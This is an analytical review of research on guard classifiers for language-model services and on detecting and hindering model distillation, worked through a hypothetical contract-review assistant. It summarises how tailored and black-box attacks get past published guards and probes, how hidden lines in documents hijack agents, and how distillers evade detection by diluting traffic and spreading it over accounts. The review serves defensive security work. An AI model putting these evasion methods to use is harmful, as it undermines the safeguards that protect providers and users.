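*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that screens prompts on ordinary processors (CPUs) and sends only the doubtful ones to a graphics processor (GPU). The cascade applies a list of text patterns, then a classifier based on word frequencies, then a small neural network on the GPU. On attacks from the same sources as its training data, the best CPU classifier scored an F1 of 0.968, against 0.974 for a two-billion-parameter model that cost five times as much to run. The CPU classifier also did far better on deliberately garbled spelling (0.948 against 0.687).

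The CPU classifier labelled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources (2,307 of 3,196) as harmless, mostly with too much confidence for the cascade to escalate them, and the GPU stage recovered only 397. The classifier gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data, so it has little basis for recognising a new style of attack. A cascade can't correct mistakes that its first stage makes with high confidence. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their first model's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, even though this meant escalating much harmless traffic.

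The GPU network alone was also faster than the full cascade on familiar attacks (24 ms against 33 ms) and more accurate (0.960 against 0.911). The cascade is cheaper to run, but it would save little at the contract assistant's scale. Majhi and colleagues estimate that running the GPU network on a million requests costs $6.80, assuming the machine is never idle. Even renting the machine for a whole day costs only about $24, so a company of this size should run the GPU network on everything.

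Chen's COGNIT-Guard also pairs a CPU classifier with a small neural network, which runs on a Huawei accelerator chip. In a live test, 5.4% of queries went to the accelerator, and the delay averaged 41.6 ms, with a 95th percentile of 76 ms. The neural network alone takes only 21.8 ms, while the CPU classifier, which is meant to be the lighter check, takes 38.9 ms. The cascade is faster than sending every query to the neural network only if one counts the 28.8 ms spent getting each escalated query to the accelerator, and a better connection might remove most of that. The test raised no false alarms, but it included only 48 harmless queries, so a true rate of 6% is still plausible.

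*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning and applies a simple classifier to them. The fastest version has a mean delay of 53 ms and a P99 of 326 ms. The researchers timed only 100 prompts, so the P99 depends on one or two slow ones, but it shows that the slowest requests can take much longer than the mean even without a cascade. In the accuracy tests, decoding hidden text before classifying it raised detection of encoded attacks from 7% to 100%. At the default threshold of 0.25, the classifier missed every attack in another family, which wraps harmful requests in a respectable-looking structure. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 examples with no false alarms among 2,000 everyday prompts. But the researchers chose 0.03 after seeing those attacks, and results on everyday prompts are weak evidence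 of how often the classifier would wrongly flag lawyers' questions.

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner-8B writes about 270 tokens each time and takes 792 ms. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) trains a guard of the same size to reason in its internal states without producing text. A separate model can write an explanation later if an auditor wants one. The delay fell to 57 ms, and average F1 over three tasks rose slightly, from 84.0 to 84.9. But Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which is half the size and does no such reasoning, scored 84.5 in 54 ms, so the reasoning may add little.

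| Design | Reported delay | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Majhi and colleagues | 33 ms mean | One prompt at a time, 32-core server and A100 GPU |
| Chen | 42 ms mean, 76 ms P95 | 130 queries, Xeon CPU and Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 53 ms mean, 326 ms P99 | 100 prompts, Tesla T4 GPU |
| Liu and colleagues | 57 ms per input | Batches of eight inputs |

This table can't be used to rank the designs because the hardware and test prompts differ. Liu and colleagues timed Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard from Meta, at 29 ms per input, while Chen lists it among guards that take roughly 200 to 600 ms. If the batch figures are the total time for a batch divided by its number of inputs, a real user would wait longer than 57 ms. A security team should time each candidate on its own hardware, with its own documents, at its busiest hour.

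### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a defence works, because real attackers change their approach after each refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each, and got past all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the success rates of these attacks above 90%, and cites an earlier study in which tailored attacks beat eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. It attributes both results to attackers who could inspect the model or locate the classifier's decision boundary. Customers of a hosted service start with less information, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI after more than 600,000 queries to each. Offline detection should have a good chance of noticing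 that many queries.

Success rates per attempt look lower when ordinary models face human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is too high when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at that rate would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a supplier could make hundreds of attempts at once by putting a hidden line into contracts for that many tenants.

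Adding more safeguards is the usual response. It works well if they fail on different inputs. Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the general formula, in which a and b are the shares that each safeguard lets through and ρ is the correlation between their failures:

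share passing both = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises from 1% to 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, with attack prompts tailored to each safeguard. Without safeguards, one automated attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard classifier reduced this to 3%, a method that compares answers to several altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard classifier 19% of the time. Together, the seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests in a test, more than the 60% predicted from measuring each one alone. Adding more safeguards to the most effective one may therefore increase false refusals without improving protection.

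In support of probes, which read a model's internal representations, Anthropic argues that attackers find these much harder to manipulate than the model's output. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in ordinary tests but blocked none of the tailored attacks, which moved its scores into the harmless range. That probe read a single layer of a small model, and the attacker could test every prompt against it. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, works with an external classifier and faces attackers who cannot see its score. Cunningham and colleagues also found less agreement between the scores of the probe and an external classifier than between those of two external classifiers, as a useful combination requires. Probes are therefore a good addition to other defences if the provider keeps their scores secret, but a poor choice as the only defence.

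A guard's recall can also exaggerate its value because the model refuses many attacks on its own, and the guard is useful only for the rest. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guards on 647 requests from three collections and found that every guard caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. On one collection, Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of the refused requests but only 2% of the answered ones. The gap was much smaller for WildGuard, at 68% against 64%. Security teams should therefore measure a guard's recall only on attacks that their own model would answer without the guard.

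### Refusing harmless requests

Guards differ widely in how they balance misses against false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 flagged harmless material far more often than they missed harmful material. PolyGuard-8B was among the more balanced, missing 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. However, its F1 score for final answers fell to 30% under one type of attack.

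Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that contain alarming terms. A guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the prompts in one such test. This rate can't be compared with the 0.05% of all traffic that Anthropic's system refuses, because ordinary traffic contains few such prompts. If 1% of the contract assistant's requests resembled them, a 4% error rate would produce 400 wrongful refusals a day, mostly for lawyers in a few specialisms.

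Training on the right examples greatly reduces false alarms. Chen's neural network flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal questions (36%) before it was trained on legal examples, and one afterwards. Before training, adding criminal-law terms to neutral questions was enough to make it raise many more false alarms. But on a general set of safety questions, the share of harmless ones it flagged rose from 25% to 27% after training. Mixing 458 general examples into the training brought that down to 20% without new errors on the legal questions. The contract assistant's owner could do the same with harmless requests from its own tenants, if their contracts allow it, but would have to test the result on other subjects too.

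### Limiting what an agent can read and do

Every classifier misses some attacks, so it matters what a hijacked assistant can do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The secrets in that test were known in advance, which presumably made them easy to search for. Developers of a contract assistant can't list every confidential sentence, but they can use ordinary code to check where the assistant is sending text.

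The assistant's owner could limit it to contracts that the signed-in lawyer may open and email addresses that the tenant has used before. The owner could also stop the assistant from sending anything after it reads a document from outside the firm, until the lawyer starts a new task. These limits work even if nobody recognises the attack. They don't stop a hidden line of text from distorting the assistant's advice about a clause, so screening is still needed.

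Limits on what the assistant can do will block some legitimate tasks, and the company can estimate how many from its logs before it imposes any limits. If the assistant sends 2,000 emails a day to new addresses, forbidding them would block at most 0.2% of its million daily requests. Forbidding the assistant to send anything after it reads an outside document might block far more, since contract lawyers routinely review a supplier's draft and then reply to the supplier.

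A less drastic option is to judge each action before it runs. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. The paper's guard keeps a running summary of the task and estimates both the immediate danger of an action and the danger accumulated over the steps so far. It adds 25 ms per call. In a live test, it reached a safety rate of 73% and a task utility of 90%, the best balance among the guards compared. That safety rate is still too low for a guard like this to be a tenant's only protection against a hijacked assistant exposing its archive.

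False alarms account for most of the safe tasks that an agent stops completing when a guard is added. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guards on agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Without a guard, the agent completed 62% of safe tasks. Llama Guard, checking what the agent perceived, raised false alarms on 2.7% of them, and completion fell only to 59%. EMBGuard, checking the agent's detailed plan, raised false alarms on 27%, and completion fell to 45%. Plans tend to look more dangerous than the tasks they serve, probably because they contain verbs that sound risky out of context. Most guards also slowed the agent, by a factor of up to 2.2. The one variant of Llama Guard that made the agent faster raised false alarms on 18% of safe tasks, so it may have been faster because it ended many tasks early.

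Approval prompts leave the decision to the user, but users learn to click through them, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The main thing to control is therefore how often the prompts appear. Each of the contract assistant's 40,000 users would see about 25 prompts a day if it asked for approval on every request, but about one every 20 days if it asked only before sending an email to a new address.

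The confirmation prompt also has to show what will happen. A hijacked model could describe an email to a stranger as a routine reply, so the application's code, not the model, should supply the recipient and attachments shown on the screen. A lawyer who sees an unfamiliar address beside 300 attached contracts has a reasonable chance of stopping the email.

### Turning safeguards against other users

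An attacker can also trigger a safeguard deliberately to deny the service to others. Ahmed and colleagues note that guards need to withstand prompts crafted to make them block legitimate requests. In a service that retrieves documents, the attacker does not need an account. If a supplier's contract contains a passage that triggers the guard and the service refuses the whole request, every question that retrieves that contract will fail. The better response is to leave the passage out, answer from the remaining documents, and tell the user which document is missing.

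Cascades can also be overloaded, because the slower check has limited capacity. At 200 ms per check, a single machine can handle five a second. With 4% of requests escalated, the contract assistant needs about one every two seconds. If an attacker sent five doubtful requests a second, the machine would fall behind, and after ten minutes an honest user's escalated request would wait nearly a minute. Average delay would rise little at first, since most requests never reach that queue. Limiting escalations per tenant and giving each tenant a separate queue confines the delays to the tenant whose account the attacker is using.

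The company also has to decide in advance what happens when a check is overloaded. If the service refuses everything it cannot check, an attacker can deny service to users by overloading the check. If it lets unchecked requests through, an attacker can overload the check and then send the real attack. For the contract assistant, it makes sense to answer unchecked questions and log them for later review, but to hold unchecked emails until the check recovers.

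Attackers can also exploit account penalties. Someone with a stolen login could send forbidden requests, hoping the model provider will suspend the whole application. Attaching safety identifiers to requests reduces this risk.

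## Recognising model extraction from patterns of use

Guard classifiers miss most model extraction because the requests rarely contain anything forbidden. Someone training a copy of a contract-review assistant can ask it which clauses carry penalties, just as a lawyer would. The provider therefore has to look at how many such questions arrive, what subjects they cover and who sends them.

Extraction can mean copying a model's behaviour, usually by distillation, or calculating its parameters from its outputs. Stealing stored weights is different because the thief copies the model's files from a server or a backup and sends no queries. The evidence of such theft is in access logs and network traffic, and the usual defences are encryption and access control. Researchers score a behavioural copy by its accuracy on a task and by its agreement with the original, which is the share of test questions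 on which both give the same answer, right or wrong.

### From unnatural queries to ordinary questions

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) traces the field to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that systematic queries to a prediction API, a programming interface that returns a model's outputs, could reconstruct the model behind it. For a simple model, this takes only school algebra. A logistic regression turns d inputs into a probability p through

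ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query with known inputs gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, where d is the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore recover all the parameters of a credit-scoring model with 20 inputs from 21 well-chosen queries, if the service returns exact probabilities. Large language models have billions of parameters and usually return text, so attackers mostly copy their behaviour. However, Dai and Dong cite a 2024 attack that recovered part of a production model.

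Early detectors looked for unnatural queries. Attackers targeting image classifiers often made queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which produced unusual distances between them. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measured the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbour among the account's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users, and PRADA raised an alarm when an account's distances did not. SEAT, from 2021, counted pairs of suspiciously similar images submitted by the same account. The PRADA paper reports that it caught every attack on image models without a false alarm, and the SEAT paper reports that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts.

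Attackers can extract a language model without artificial queries, using sentences from Wikipedia or questions from a public exam collection instead. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests the older detectors on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so it did no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users' streams and 15.0% of attackers'. Two methods that score each query separately ranked a random extraction query as more unusual than a random query from an honest user 49.5% and 70.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

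### Comparing a set of questions with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong instead compare whole sets of queries. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or several, and uses only their text. A small sentence encoder converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. The detector then tests whether these embeddings could plausibly have come from the same source as those of past legitimate queries.

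The test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity function, k, which equals 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a set X of incoming queries and a set Y of past ones,

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y)

To compare two sets of queries, X and Y, add the average similarity within each set and subtract twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same source, queries in X are as similar to those in Y as they are to each other, and the terms cancel. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 within honest traffic, 0.5 within a distiller's narrower set of questions, and 0.25 between the two. The result is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3. For two sets of honest traffic, it would be 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

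The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from comparing 1,000 pairs of honest sets, so the method needs no examples of attacks. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows, although a 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5%. This is probably because the detector averages each incoming window's score over 20 samples of past traffic, which makes the scores vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one sample instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

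An attacker can weaken the signal by mixing in honest queries. If 5% of a window is attack traffic, its average position, in the space that the similarity function defines, moves only 5% of the way from honest traffic towards the attacker's. MMD² measures the square of that distance, so it falls to 0.05², or 0.25%, of its value for a window of pure attack traffic. The tests covered 14 pairings of an attack with a source of honest queries:

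| Attack queries in the window | Expected MMD², relative to pure attack | Windows detected, average of 14 pairings | Exam questions in a fixed template | Wikipedia text among yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 93.7% | 100% | 51.3% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 59.0% | 100% | 4.0% |

At a 5% share, the average of 59% combines attacks that the detector always caught with others that it almost always missed. Attackers who paste varied questions into one template are easy to catch even when their queries are mixed with far more honest traffic, while those whose text resembles the honest traffic are harder to catch.

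On five of the pairings, increasing the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised detection from 1.2% to 74.4% when attack queries made up 5% of the window. Random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so if an attacker halves the share of attack queries, the defender needs about four times as many queries in total.

The contract assistant's million daily requests would fill 667 windows, so a 0.3% false-positive rate per window would produce two false alarms a day. One alternative method caught more attacks at a 5% share (70.5%) but flagged 14.2% of honest windows, which would produce about 95 false alarms a day. The MMD detector needs little computation. In one timing test, it took 1.3 seconds per window, or about 15 minutes for a day's traffic.

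The legitimate traffic in these tests was easy to recognise, however. In each pairing it came from a single source, such as film reviews or news articles, and the detector's reference sample came from the same source. Only one pairing used real chat logs, and none included a heavy legitimate user whose questions differ from everyone else's. MMD detects only that a set of questions differs from the reference sample, which can happen for reasons other than theft. A tenant that handles only shipping contracts would differ from the contract assistant's other tenants every week. The company could instead compare each tenant's questions with that tenant's earlier ones, but this would miss a distiller that has been copying since its first day, because its new questions would match its earlier ones.

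The reference sample also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of it, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from about 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because the traffic it treated as normal now included the attack. A provider that has failed to notice a campaign for months could easily have a contaminated reference sample.

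Attackers who know the detection method can choose queries that resemble those of honest users. In a test on copying a film-review classifier, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of a window, though the detector still caught every window in which they made up 10% or more. Choosing queries this way also cut the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the accuracy gained over guessing. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that stronger attackers might preserve more of that gain, for example by selecting from a larger pool of queries.

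### Decoys for software that reads the answers

Dai and Dong aim to waste the attacker's queries. Their method targets software that picks out concepts from each answer and bases its next queries on those where its copy of the model has the highest uncertainty. Once a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence to each answer mentioning a decoy, which is a true but useless piece of knowledge. A medical example is humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that imbalances of bodily fluids cause disease. If the attacker asks about the decoy, the answer mentions more decoys, leading the attacker through a network of 1,500. The researchers call this network a honeypot, the security term for a fake target that attracts attackers. They kept a decoy only if training a test model on it improved the model's score on real tasks by two percentage points or less.

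In the main experiment, an attacker used 500 queries to GPT-4.1 to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The decoys lowered the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical exam questions from 62.3% to 54.1%, and its average agreement across five medical, financial and legal tests from 44.0% to 37.8%. The accuracy of answers to legitimate users did not fall.

The benefit nearly disappears against attackers who don't use the answers to choose their next questions. When the attacker sent questions resembling those in the exam, agreement fell by 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the true effect may be zero. Splitting the 500 queries over 20 sessions reduced the effect to 1.1 points. The decoys would probably do little to hinder a large campaign that sends prepared prompts in bulk.

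Whether heavy legitimate users are safe depends on how the service decides that a session is suspicious. Each question gets a score:

- 0.20 to start with
- 0.15 more if it has at least eight tokens
- 0.15 more if it contains a word such as "define" or "explain"
- 0.0014 for every question so far in the session, up to 0.35

Decoys begin when a question scores above 0.6. Dai and Dong tested 8,242 exam questions individually and 500 simulated sessions of 50 questions, and found no false alarms. But the scoring formula guarantees this result, because a single question can score at most 0.501 and the fiftieth in a session at most 0.57. They also tested four kinds of heavy user, including a medical student who asks for many definitions and a person cramming for an exam. These tests produced no false alarms either, but the longest sessions had only 100 questions.

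The problem would be much worse in longer sessions. A long question containing "explain" passes 0.6 from the 72nd question of a session onwards, and any question of eight tokens or more passes it from the 179th. A law firm that checked 300 clauses with the contract assistant in one session would find references to obsolete legal ideas in over a third of the answers, even if its questions contained none of the listed words.

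Some of the published results also contradict the formula. The paper reports that the detector typically flagged attackers at the fifth query, although no score can reach 0.6 that early, and that attackers' scores averaged 0.86, although the maximum is 0.85. The reported gap between attackers and heavy users is therefore unreliable. Decoys may provide better evidence. Lawyers rarely ask several follow-up questions about an abolished court procedure, so an account that pursues dozens of such leads is probably running software that harvests answers.

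### Campaigns across thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive questions |
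| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, less than half of one 1,500-query window. Some accounts were presumably much busier than others, but a detector examining each account separately would have had too little data on many of them. Moonshot's campaign also used varied account types, which made it harder to recognise as one operation.

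Anthropic reports that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is fairly strong evidence of who was responsible. However, Anthropic did not publish the underlying records or an estimate of how many honest accounts it had wrongly included. It also competes with the companies it accused, and used the same announcement to argue for US export controls on advanced chips.

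In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get round regional restrictions, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies also tested answer quality to detect countermeasures.

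The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't establish the agencies' conclusion that distillation is central to these companies' model development. The number of queries shows how much data a company collected, but not how much its models' abilities depend on that data. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year, so they can have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

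China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including Americans. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. According to a separate Chinese statement, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, large US multinationals also regard distillation as common practice.

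CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that US AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work. This gives the charge of double standards some force, but the fact that distillation is common does not answer the complaint from Anthropic and the US agencies. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and object that the companies accused of it broke the terms of service and used fraudulent accounts to get round access restrictions.

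### Linking the accounts

A provider can look for shared details among accounts that claim to be unrelated.

**Payment and registration details** are the simplest to compare. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and SecureWorld's summary of the advisory mentions groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details.

**Timing** can show that one system is distributing work among many accounts. Anthropic observed synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts and interpreted it as load balancing, meaning that requests were spread evenly to increase throughput and avoid detection. A provider could compare accounts' hourly request counts to see which rise and fall together, or check whether one account becomes busy just after another loses access.

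**Infrastructure** includes network addresses, software versions and other details that accompany a request. Proxies can hide these, and SecureWorld reports that some of the accused companies strip identifying details automatically.

Prompt structure is harder to hide because the distiller needs consistent training data. If the provider replaces names, numbers and subject matter with blanks, thousands of different prompts may share one template. Anthropic's paraphrased example, which would look harmless on its own, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning".

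Coincidental matches become a problem when a provider compares every account with every other. The contract assistant's 40,000 users form about 800 million pairs. A signal that wrongly links one in 10,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 80,000 false links. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rate would reduce that to about eight.

The signals are often not independent, though. The 20 or so lawyers at a typical tenant pay through one account, use one office network, work the same hours and may share a list of standard questions, so they could match on all four signals without doing anything wrong. Such links are suspicious only between accounts that present themselves as separate customers. Proxy services cause a similar problem. In the 20,000-account network that Anthropic found, honest customers presumably shared payment details and infrastructure with the distillers,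 so those links identify only the reseller.

Linking accounts also gives the MMD detector enough data. In Lee's simulator, a distilling account sends about 132 requests a day and would need 11 days to fill a window of 1,500, while the 12 accounts of a typical simulated campaign would together fill one in a day. But grouping too broadly dilutes the attack. If a distiller sent 10,000 queries a day through the contract assistant, those queries would make up 1% of the traffic that reaches the model provider, and the expected MMD² would be a ten-thousandth of its value for pure attack traffic. The provider would almost certainly miss the attack unless the application company attached safety identifiers that let the provider examine users separately.

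Some warning signs can be spotted without comparing accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their limit, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A subscription that runs near its limit day and night probably serves more than one person. But a law firm that joins the contract assistant and uploads its whole archive in the first week would also reach its limit immediately, so the provider has better reason to ask the customer about these signs than to ban the account.

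The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because a campaign can divide its queries among them so that none sees the whole campaign. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and in some cases partners who had observed the same actors corroborated its findings. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies propose.

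### Can a provider tell extraction from heavy legitimate use?

A sceptic could argue that model extraction cannot be recognised from patterns of use. An honest customer might send any question that a distiller sends, so a large set of such questions might be honest too. Some honest customers do send such sets, and the provider can judge only by the questions.

Scoring queries one at a time has given poor results, which suggests that a single query usually doesn't show whether someone is extracting a model. A few kinds of request are more revealing. For example, Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This produces training data for a reasoning model, though a teacher might ask for the same thing.

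A large set of questions can be implausible even if each one is plausible. One question about penalty clauses is normal, but fifty thousand questions that follow one template and cover every branch of contract law evenly would not resemble any one firm's work. The MMD detector found every window of pure attack traffic, although the queries in those windows were hard to recognise as attacks individually.

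Honest customers who send unusual sets of questions are a more serious problem, because a benchmark run from a single paid account can consist of exactly the requests a distiller would send. Neither Liu, Guo and Dong's tests nor Dai and Dong's included such a customer, so their low false-positive rates do not show that these customers would avoid being wrongly flagged.

Besides the questions themselves, a provider has payment records, registration details, network addresses and timing. A company running a benchmark has little reason to divide it among hundreds of accounts under unrelated names, or to continue from a new account when the provider closes an old one. Together with repetitive prompts, this kind of evasion is strong evidence of distillation. Evasion alone isn't proof, since people in restricted regions use proxies for ordinary work.

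The sceptic is therefore right about a patient distiller with one account, a plausible business and modest needs. Large campaigns can't stay that inconspicuous. At the 132 requests a day of Lee's simulated distiller, one account would need about 270 years to complete MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Finishing in 90 days would take about 1,100 such accounts, which the provider might link, or one account sending 144,000 requests a day, which the provider would notice. Copying a narrow skill such as contract review may take far fewer queries, so the contract assistant's owner may find a copier harder to notice than the provider of a general-purpose model would.

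### Detection after the answers have gone

These comparisons can run offline, so they add no delay, but the distiller keeps every answer it has received. If the 12 accounts in Lee's simulated campaign trigger an alarm after one day and an investigator takes another week to confirm it, the distiller collects about 12,700 answers. Waiting for a full window from each account separately would let the distiller collect 18,000 before the first alarm.

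New models are especially exposed to extraction. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A detection method that needs weeks of data cannot protect a model in its first days, but before a release the provider could review the groups of accounts it has already linked and delay access for the most suspicious. Against a distiller it has not yet found, the provider can only make each answer less useful for training, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning.

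## Limiting what each answer gives a copier

A provider can make an answer less useful to a copier without making it worse for a customer only if the copier relies on parts of it that the customer does not. A lawyer using the contract assistant needs to know which clauses carry penalties and why. Someone training a copy can learn from the same text, but also from material the lawyer rarely looks at, such as the probability of each word and the reasoning the model produced before it answered.

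Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, proposes measuring the effect on both parties. In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. Jiang defines

distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

The provider wants both to be low. But the first measure can understate how well a defence works, because the student usually has some ability before it starts copying. Suppose a student scores 60% before distillation, 70% after ordinary distillation and 63% after distillation from a defended teacher. Its distillation effectiveness is 0.9, which makes the defence look weak, even though the defence cut the student's gain by 70%, from 10 points to 3.

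### Word probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Providers once commonly returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to recover a model's last layer.

That layer multiplies the model's internal state, a list h of d numbers, by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token:

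z = Wh

The result, z, is the list of scores. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but an internal state of only 2,000 numbers. Once an attacker has score lists from 2,000 sufficiently different prompts, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The number of lists needed to reach this point reveals d, the size of the internal state, and the lists together determine W except for the choice of coordinates. No service returned all 100,000 scores at once, but some let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so an attacker could get the service to return a few of them at a time. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

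The last layer can't answer questions without the rest of the model, so probabilities are likely more valuable to a copier as training data. If the model completes "The supplier must pay a" with "penalty" 60% of the time and "fee" 30% of the time, a student model trained on the probabilities learns how likely both words are, while one trained on a single answer gets only one of them.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that many providers have restricted probabilities because of extraction, and that few deployed models still return them. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also removed prefill, which let developers write the opening words of the model's answer.

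Both features had legitimate uses. Developers used prefill to make answers start in a fixed format. The contract assistant's owner could have the model classify clauses, then use the probabilities to send doubtful ones to a lawyer, with a threshold based on the costs of errors. Without probabilities, the owner can ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. But ten runs cost ten times as much, and if the true probability is 80%, the estimate still has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

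A copier can also estimate probabilities by repeating queries, but it needs an estimate for every word of many thousands of answers, while the contract assistant needs only one per clause. The restriction therefore adds much more to the cost of copying than to the cost of honest classification, though it inconveniences both.

### Deliberately altered answers

A provider can also change the text itself so that it teaches a student badly. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is choosing each token. If p is a token's usual probability, the model instead samples in proportion to

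p × e^(λΔ)

Here Δ is an estimate of how much training on that token would increase a student's errors on a chosen task, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't have the copier's model, so it calculates Δ using a stand-in model. If two tokens are equally likely, and λΔ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 73%.

Customers also receive the answers altered to hinder copying. Libon and colleagues report that, on school mathematics problems, lowering the accuracy of the copier's model by about 40% also lowered the original model's accuracy by 20%. Few customers would accept a contract assistant that gave 20% fewer correct answers to protect its owner from competitors.

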